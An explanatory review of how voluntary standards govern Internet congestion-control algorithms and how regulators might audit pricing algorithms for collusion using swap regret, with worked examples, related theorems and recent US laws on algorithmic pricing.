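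Duke and Fairhurst set almost no numerical limits. They do not say how much capacity a new algorithm may take from CUBIC or require it to be as gentle as the existing ones. The IETF weighs the results and decides by consensus. Each published specification must state in its abstract whether the IETF considers the algorithm safe for the Internet. An algorithm for general use that lacks evidence from large-scale deployment can get only experimental status, and companies should not make it a default or use it anywhere they can't monitor it and switch it off.

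All of this governs only what the IETF publishes. A company can use a new algorithm on its own servers without anyone's approval, and Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers don't wait for it. CUBIC was the default in Linux and carried a significant fraction of Internet connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. It became a proposed standard in 2023. BBR was in wide use while its specification was still a draft. Deploying first also has an advantage under the guidance, because measurements from large-scale deployment let an algorithm skip experimental status, though not the other tests.

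### What a standard can do without enforcement

Mishra and colleagues note that the Internet has gone many years without a congestion collapse, the main concern in 1986, and think the main reason is that most traffic used well-understood voluntary rules of this kind. Links have also become much faster, which may be part of the explanation. The voluntary rule has done less well at fair sharing, where a company can gain at others' expense without breaking the network for itself.

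Users followed the rule partly because it was already in the software they installed. They would have had to replace part of the operating system to cheat, and most had no reason to. That protection weakens when a few large companies write their own algorithms, since one engineering team can then change how a large part of the Internet's traffic behaves. But a few large companies are easier to watch. University researchers could test Google's BBR algorithm in their own laboratory because its code was public, and Google had a reputation to lose. Researchers can't test a small operator's secret software this way, and the operator has no such reputation to lose.

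Philip and colleagues propose voluntary audits to fill some of this gap. A company would publish a goal for how its algorithm shares capacity and a lower limit that triggers a repair. The limit might be that rivals using any of the five most common published algorithms get at least 25% of their fair share. The company would keep records of its tests and promise to fix any reproducible violation within a set time, such as 180 days, but it would not guarantee that its algorithm always stays above the limit. Such an audit would help distinguish honest mistakes from neglect, but unlike an audit with legal force, it would give a competitor no remedy against a company that refused to take part.

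Network operators could enforce sharing by having routers divide capacity equally among competing flows. If a sender did not slow down, most of the packets lost would then be its own, as Jacobson and Karels had hoped. If routers counted each connection separately, a service could still get more capacity by opening more connections, so the operator would also have to decide who counts as one user.

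## Auditing pricing algorithms for regret

The Internet relies on voluntary rules, but a regulator with legal authority could require every seller's pricing software to meet a condition that makes high prices hard to sustain. Interest in such requirements grew after 2020, when Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simulated sellers using Q-learning had learned to keep prices high and punish rivals that cut theirs. US courts generally look for an agreement before they find illegal collusion, so companies whose programs reach high prices independently may not be breaking the law.

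In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose letting sellers use any pricing algorithm whose data show vanishing swap regret. The regulator would test for this using the record of prices and sales, without having to judge the software or anyone's intentions.

### What regret reveals about a price

Suppose seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 per unit and seller 2 a cost of 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that leaves them better off, or neither. In equilibrium, the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If they charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead, both earn more, and seller 1's average profit is 0.1694 per buyer. But with seller 2 at 0.65, seller 1 could have averaged 0.1755 by charging 0.50, so its swap regret is about 0.006 per buyer. A seller that gives up this profit round after round is not responding competitively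 to its market, and it may be colluding.

Any seller can meet the condition on its own, because some algorithms have swap regret that vanishes no matter what competitors do. The condition also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. If each hotel's weekday price is its best response to weekday demand, none has swap regret.

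Hartline and colleagues considered two alternatives that the economist Joseph Harrington had discussed. Regulators could read the source code, but this might expose trade secrets, and a neural network's behavior is hard to predict from its code. They could also run the software on test inputs, but a company could design it to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

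### From sales records to a verdict

In each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it charged, and how much it sold. It can use cryptography to prove that it drew the price from the recorded probabilities. The regulator does not need to know the competitors' prices or the seller's exact cost, only a range that contains the cost.

Swap regret depends on what the seller would have sold at other prices, which nobody observed. The audit estimates those sales using the probabilities with which the algorithm randomly chose its prices. If the algorithm chose a price with probability 0.1 and made a sale, the audit counts it as ten sales at that price. It counts zero sales at every price the algorithm did not choose in that round. Each estimate is very noisy but correct on average, because the tenfold weight offsets the one-in-ten chance of choosing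 that price.

Let c be the seller's cost, π_t(p) the probability of price p in round t, and x_t(p) the estimated sales at that price. Over T rounds, the average gain from replacing p with q is

(1/T) × sum over rounds of π_t(p) × [(q − c) × x_t(q) − (p − c) × x_t(p)].

The audit finds the best substitute q for each price p and adds up these gains. It repeats the calculation for every cost in the plausible range and keeps the lowest total, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. It then adds a margin for statistical error. With a target regret of r, the seller passes if

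estimated regret + margin ≤ 2r.

The margin is large when the record is short or the algorithm rarely tried some prices, so a seller cannot pass by providing too little information. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the regulator has chosen. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails, also with probability at least 1 − α. A seller between these two cases may pass or fail.

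With k possible prices, a highest price of P, and a probability of at least π for every price in every round, the number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues give as sufficient is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

For ten prices up to $1, an error rate of 5%, a target of 5 cents and a minimum probability of 0.2%, the formula gives about 167 billion rounds. Raising the minimum probability to 1% reduces this to 6.8 billion. But the extra experimentation can add as much as 10 cents of regret per round, compared with 2 cents at 0.2%, and 10 cents is twice the target. Detecting a regret of 0.006, as in the market above, requires a target of about 0.003. With ten prices and a minimum probability of 0.2%, that would take about 46 trillion rounds.

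These are worst-case limits, and a better method might need far less data. But they suggest that the audit suits large online markets, and that small markets may never produce enough sales for it to pass or fail anyone reliably.

A seller can become auditable without replacing its algorithm by choosing a random price in a small share of rounds and letting the algorithm choose in the rest. Hartline and colleagues prove that this adds little regret if the algorithm can tolerate skipped rounds, as no-regret algorithms can.

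### Fewer forced experiments

The original audit requires sellers to charge every price with some probability, including prices they would never want to charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by making the least favourable assumption about untried prices. Demand does not rise with price, so sales at an untried price can be no higher than at the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the audit assumes every buyer would have bought.

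If a shop charges $2.99 but never $3.00, this rule adds at most one cent per sale to its estimated regret. But if seller 1 in the example never charged more than 0.60, the auditor would assume that it could have sold just as much at 0.95, and its estimated regret would be very large. Sellers therefore still have to try some prices well above and below their usual ones, though not every price in between.

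The 2025 paper proves that this method is at least as permissive as any other that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret. It also shows how to estimate the price probabilities from the prices charged, if the probabilities change slowly. This helps when a company has not stored the probabilities or does not want to disclose them.

### Passing with the wrong cost

The regulator does not know a seller's cost, so a price that is too high for the true cost may look competitive if the regulator assumes a higher cost. In the example, a seller with a cost of about 0.26 would best respond to a rival's price of 0.65 by charging 0.60. Seller 1 can therefore pass the audit at a collusive price if the regulator thinks its cost could be that high.

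Hartline and colleagues tested this in the same market with two Q-learning sellers, 19 possible prices and 100 runs of a million rounds each. In most runs the sellers settled on 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. If the pass mark were 0.006, ignoring the margin for error, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator found 0.30 plausible. The seller did not have to lie, since the algorithm used the true cost throughout.

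The paper's remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry before running the test. Software vendors could also record the costs their customers enter. Either step reduces the audit's appeal, which was that regulators could apply a fixed rule to the data without a long inquiry into each market.

The audit can also fail a seller that is merely bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a seller that wants profit has no reason to use a poor one.

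### What a pass says about future prices

If every seller's swap regret approaches zero, the frequencies of their price combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria. This rules out lasting collusion at prices that are not best responses, but it does not make prices settle. Hartline shows that in a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalizes ties, two players who take turns best-responding to each other cycle forever through the six combinations that are not ties, and neither has any swap regret. Sellers could likewise pass every audit while their prices cycled.

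A pass also applies only to the period that the data cover. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one. Under the 2025 paper's definition, this seller passes even if the regulator knows about the coin. The paper proves that no test of the data alone could reliably estimate such an algorithm's average regret, because the data come from only one of its two possible behaviours. An operator that wanted to forecast prices would have to keep auditing and would still need to know how the algorithms adjust.

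### Why ordinary regret is too weak a test

Many common algorithms guarantee only that ordinary regret vanishes, so a regulator might prefer to require only that. Hartline, Long and Zhang show how a seller with private information could exploit this weaker requirement. Suppose seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 averages about 0.178 per buyer, just above the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its average to about 0.191. Swap regret captures this missed gain because it measures how much the seller could have gained by replacing each price separately.

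The 2025 paper shows that ordinary regret is too weak even without private information. In its example, two sellers with no costs can charge 1, 2 or 3. In the best correlated equilibrium, both charge 2, and seller 1 earns 1.23 a round while seller 2 earns 0.77. Seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm, such as exponential weights, that almost always picks the price that would have earned the most in total so far. The table shows what seller 2 earns per round at the two prices seller 1 uses to manipulate it.

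| Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.300 | just under 0.385 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 1.230 | 1.155 |

Seller 1 charges 1 for 1,000 rounds and then 3 for 1,100 rounds. Seller 2 also charges 1 at first, but switches to 3 soon after seller 1 raises its price, because 3 then has the higher total payoff. Seller 2's best response would now be to charge 2. But the total payoff from charging 2 fell about 85 behind that from charging 3 during the first 1,000 rounds. It regains only 0.075 per round, so it would need about 1,133 rounds to catch up, and the game ends after 1,100.

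Seller 1 earns 2,644.5 in total, compared with 2,583 in the equilibrium, and seller 2 earns about 1,655.5, compared with 1,617. Each would have earned about the same by always charging 3, and less by always charging any other price, so both pass a test of ordinary regret. Both would fail a swap-regret audit with enough data and a low enough target, because seller 1 would have gained 155 by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 would have gained about 82.5 by charging 2 whenever it charged 3.

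The harm to buyers in this example is small. They pay 3 in more than half the rounds, but prices are low at the start, so the average price rises only from 2 to about 2.05. The example shows that the weaker test can miss manipulation, but it doesn't show that such manipulation would be very profitable.

A no-swap-regret algorithm resists this trick because, in effect, it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it chose each price. Once seller 2 switched to a price of 3, the record for that price would contain only rounds in which seller 1 also charged 3, and would quickly show that a price of 2 was better. More generally, Yuan Deng and colleagues proved in 2019, as Hartline's review describes, that in the long run an opponent cannot earn more against a no-swap-regret learner than by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner respond. Such a commitment can still be enough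 to keep prices high.

### High prices without threats

Economists often define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level without such a scheme. In the paper's basic model, two sellers have no costs, a buyer will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price gets the sale. With many possible prices, competition drives the price close to zero.

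Seller 1 uses any no-regret algorithm, and seller 2 looks for a profitable way to price against it. Suppose seller 2 draws a random price between 0 and 1 each round. If seller 1 charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge ½. Seller 1 then earns ¼ a round and seller 2 earns ⅛. The average price paid is 0.375, even though seller 2 never reacts to seller 1.

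Seller 2 can do much better by choosing its random prices carefully. Suppose it never charges less than some price a, and charges more than any higher price p with probability a/p. It charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability a. Seller 1 now earns about a at any price between a and 1, and seller 2 can adjust its probabilities slightly to make a price just below 1 the most attractive. Seller 2 then wins whenever it charges less than that and earns

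a × ln(1/a),

which is largest at a = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures by computing the best strategy for up to 200 possible prices. What they prove in general is much weaker. Their bound guarantees seller 2 only about 0.01 per round, though it applies to every no-regret algorithm.

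These results also cover sellers with no swap regret, since having no swap regret implies having no ordinary regret. If seller 1 has no swap regret, the two sellers' algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Both sellers are maximising their profits, and neither threatens the other.

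Hartline, Wang and Zhang answer that seller 2 would fail their audit. Seller 1 almost always charges just under 1, so seller 2 could have earned nearly 1 a round by always charging slightly less. It earns 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63. Hartline and colleagues also ask a different question, which test would rule out high prices, whereas Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask what causes them and whether to call them collusion.

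This answer is convincing only if the audit covers both sellers. A platform that audited only seller 1 would find no fault, even while buyers paid three quarters of the monopoly price. A regulator also couldn't count on seller 2 to volunteer, because if seller 2 adopted a no-swap-regret algorithm too, competition would push both sellers' profits close to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, the prices they charge become competitive in this model, which is a stronger result than convergence of the average. But the theorem's bound on how long this takes includes a factor of k^(3k) for k possible prices, or about 10⁷⁸ for 20 prices, which is too large to be useful for predicting how soon it happens.

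### Learning that creates valuable information

Some proposed laws try to stop pricing algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang showed in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (July 2026) that learning with no swap regret sometimes has to create valuable information. They call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if no player earns more than it could have earned with one fixed action, so a mediator's private advice is worth nothing to the players. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, because the players randomise independently and a player's own action reveals nothing about the others'.

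Their main example has a single learner with three actions and an environment with two states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The environment stays in state 1 for the first T/2 rounds and in state 2 for the rest. Always playing action 1 would earn T/4 − T/2 = −T/4. Always playing action 2 would earn −T/2 + T/2 = 0, and action 3 always earns 0, so the best fixed action earns 0.

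A learner with no swap regret earns at least T/4. For simplicity, suppose its swap regret is exactly zero. It must play action 1 throughout state 1, because it doesn't know that the state will change, and any other choice would cause regret if the state stayed the same. It has therefore earned T/4 by the halfway point.

Let t be the number of rounds in which it still plays action 1 after the change. Its total from action 1 is then T/4 − t. Replacing action 1 with action 3 would have earned zero, so t can be at most T/4. In the other rounds of state 2 it cannot play action 3, because action 2 would have been better every time. It therefore plays action 2 for T/2 − t rounds, and its total is

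(T/4 − t) + (T/2 − t) = 3T/4 − 2t ≥ T/4.

With 1,000 rounds, the learner earns 250 in the first half. It can lose at most 250 by playing action 1 for too long, and then earns at least 250 from action 2. It beats every fixed action because its choices have become correlated with the state. It learned about the change from its own payoffs, without receiving a message.

In the full theorem, another learner replaces the environment. This learner must be smooth, meaning it shifts only gradually between two actions with nearly equal payoffs. Exponential weights and gradient ascent qualify, as do their standard no-swap-regret versions. For any no-swap-regret algorithm playing against such a learner, there are games in which average play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium, however long play continues.

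A rule that banned algorithms from sharing useful information, even through their effects on the market, would therefore conflict with a rule that required no swap regret. Hartline and colleagues argue that a blanket ban on this implicit sharing could exclude the algorithms that compete best. They would rather have regulators test outcomes, give legal protection to algorithms that pass, and look closely at vendors that combine data from competing companies.

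The theorem also limits what an audit can predict. Since every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, average play in these games also stays away from every Nash equilibrium. A regulator that treated the Nash price as the only competitive price might therefore accuse sellers that had passed the audit.

However, these are constructed games, and the construction changes with the number of rounds. The 2026 paper also cites proofs that common algorithms reach Nash equilibrium in certain auctions and pricing games. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every game, but it doesn't show how often real markets behave like the example.

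### What current laws prohibit

The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The definition, quoted in Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law also forbids coercing anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends.

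Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that the bill originally would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data, but legislators dropped the ban. According to Alston & Bird (2025), the final definition covers competitor data even if they are public. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law does not affect companies' own proprietary pricing tools. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, concludes that the algorithm provision prohibits the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard.

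The Q-learning sellers that settled on 0.60 and 0.65 would probably fall outside this law, since each ran its own algorithm and they had no agreement. Two sellers could also license the same no-swap-regret program without it counting as a common pricing algorithm, if it learned only from each seller's own sales. If the program also read competitors' prices, it would count as one, but using it would still be legal without a conspiracy or coercion.

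New York's 2025 law, bill A1417B, applies only to residential rents. It targets software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents or other lease terms, and landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow the recommendations. San Francisco had gone further in 2024 by banning automated rent-setting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang object that this ban also rules out algorithms that would make the rental market more competitive.

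The federal bill S.232, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, would restrict pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. It would also let antitrust enforcers demand reports on how a company's algorithms work. Its sponsors introduced it on January 23, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The July 2026 paper still lists it as a proposal.

None of these four measures prescribes a learning rule or caps regret. They regulate agreements, pricing software and its input data, whereas the audit would test the prices the software sets. The 2026 paper counts the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, but California's law is much narrower. The theorem is a stronger argument against a general requirement that algorithms be independent than against a ban on pooling competitors' confidential data, because the learner in the example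 needed only its own payoffs.

### Rules that a marketplace can set itself

An online marketplace may be able to lower prices without auditing anyone by choosing which products buyers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules for making this choice in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest offers. A more elaborate one also rewards a seller in later rounds for cutting its price, as long as the price stays low.

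A simplified version shows how the second rule can break up collusion. Two sellers have no costs, and buyers will pay up to 1. The marketplace shows only one seller, which keeps the position unless it raises its price or the other seller undercuts it by more than 0.6. If the displayed seller charges 1, the hidden one earns nothing, so it gains by cutting its price to just under 0.4 and taking over the position. It can then keep the position, because the first seller would have to charge less than zero to win it back.

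Taking turns at a high price would not work either. Each seller would average about 0.5 a round, but the one on display could cut its price to 0.6, keep the position permanently and earn 0.6 every round, so even very patient sellers would have a reason to cut prices. But under the simplest rule, a competitor can match a price cut in the next round, so sellers who care about future profits may decide not to cut.

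Johnson and colleagues also simulated markets with Q-learning sellers and found that these rules can benefit both buyers and the marketplace, but that the gains may depend on taking past prices into account and treating sellers unequally. The marketplace needs to know only the prices, not the sellers' costs or algorithms, and it does not need billions of rounds of data. But buyers who would have preferred a hidden product lose out, and the method works only where one company controls what buyers see, which is usually not the case in a city's rental market, for example.
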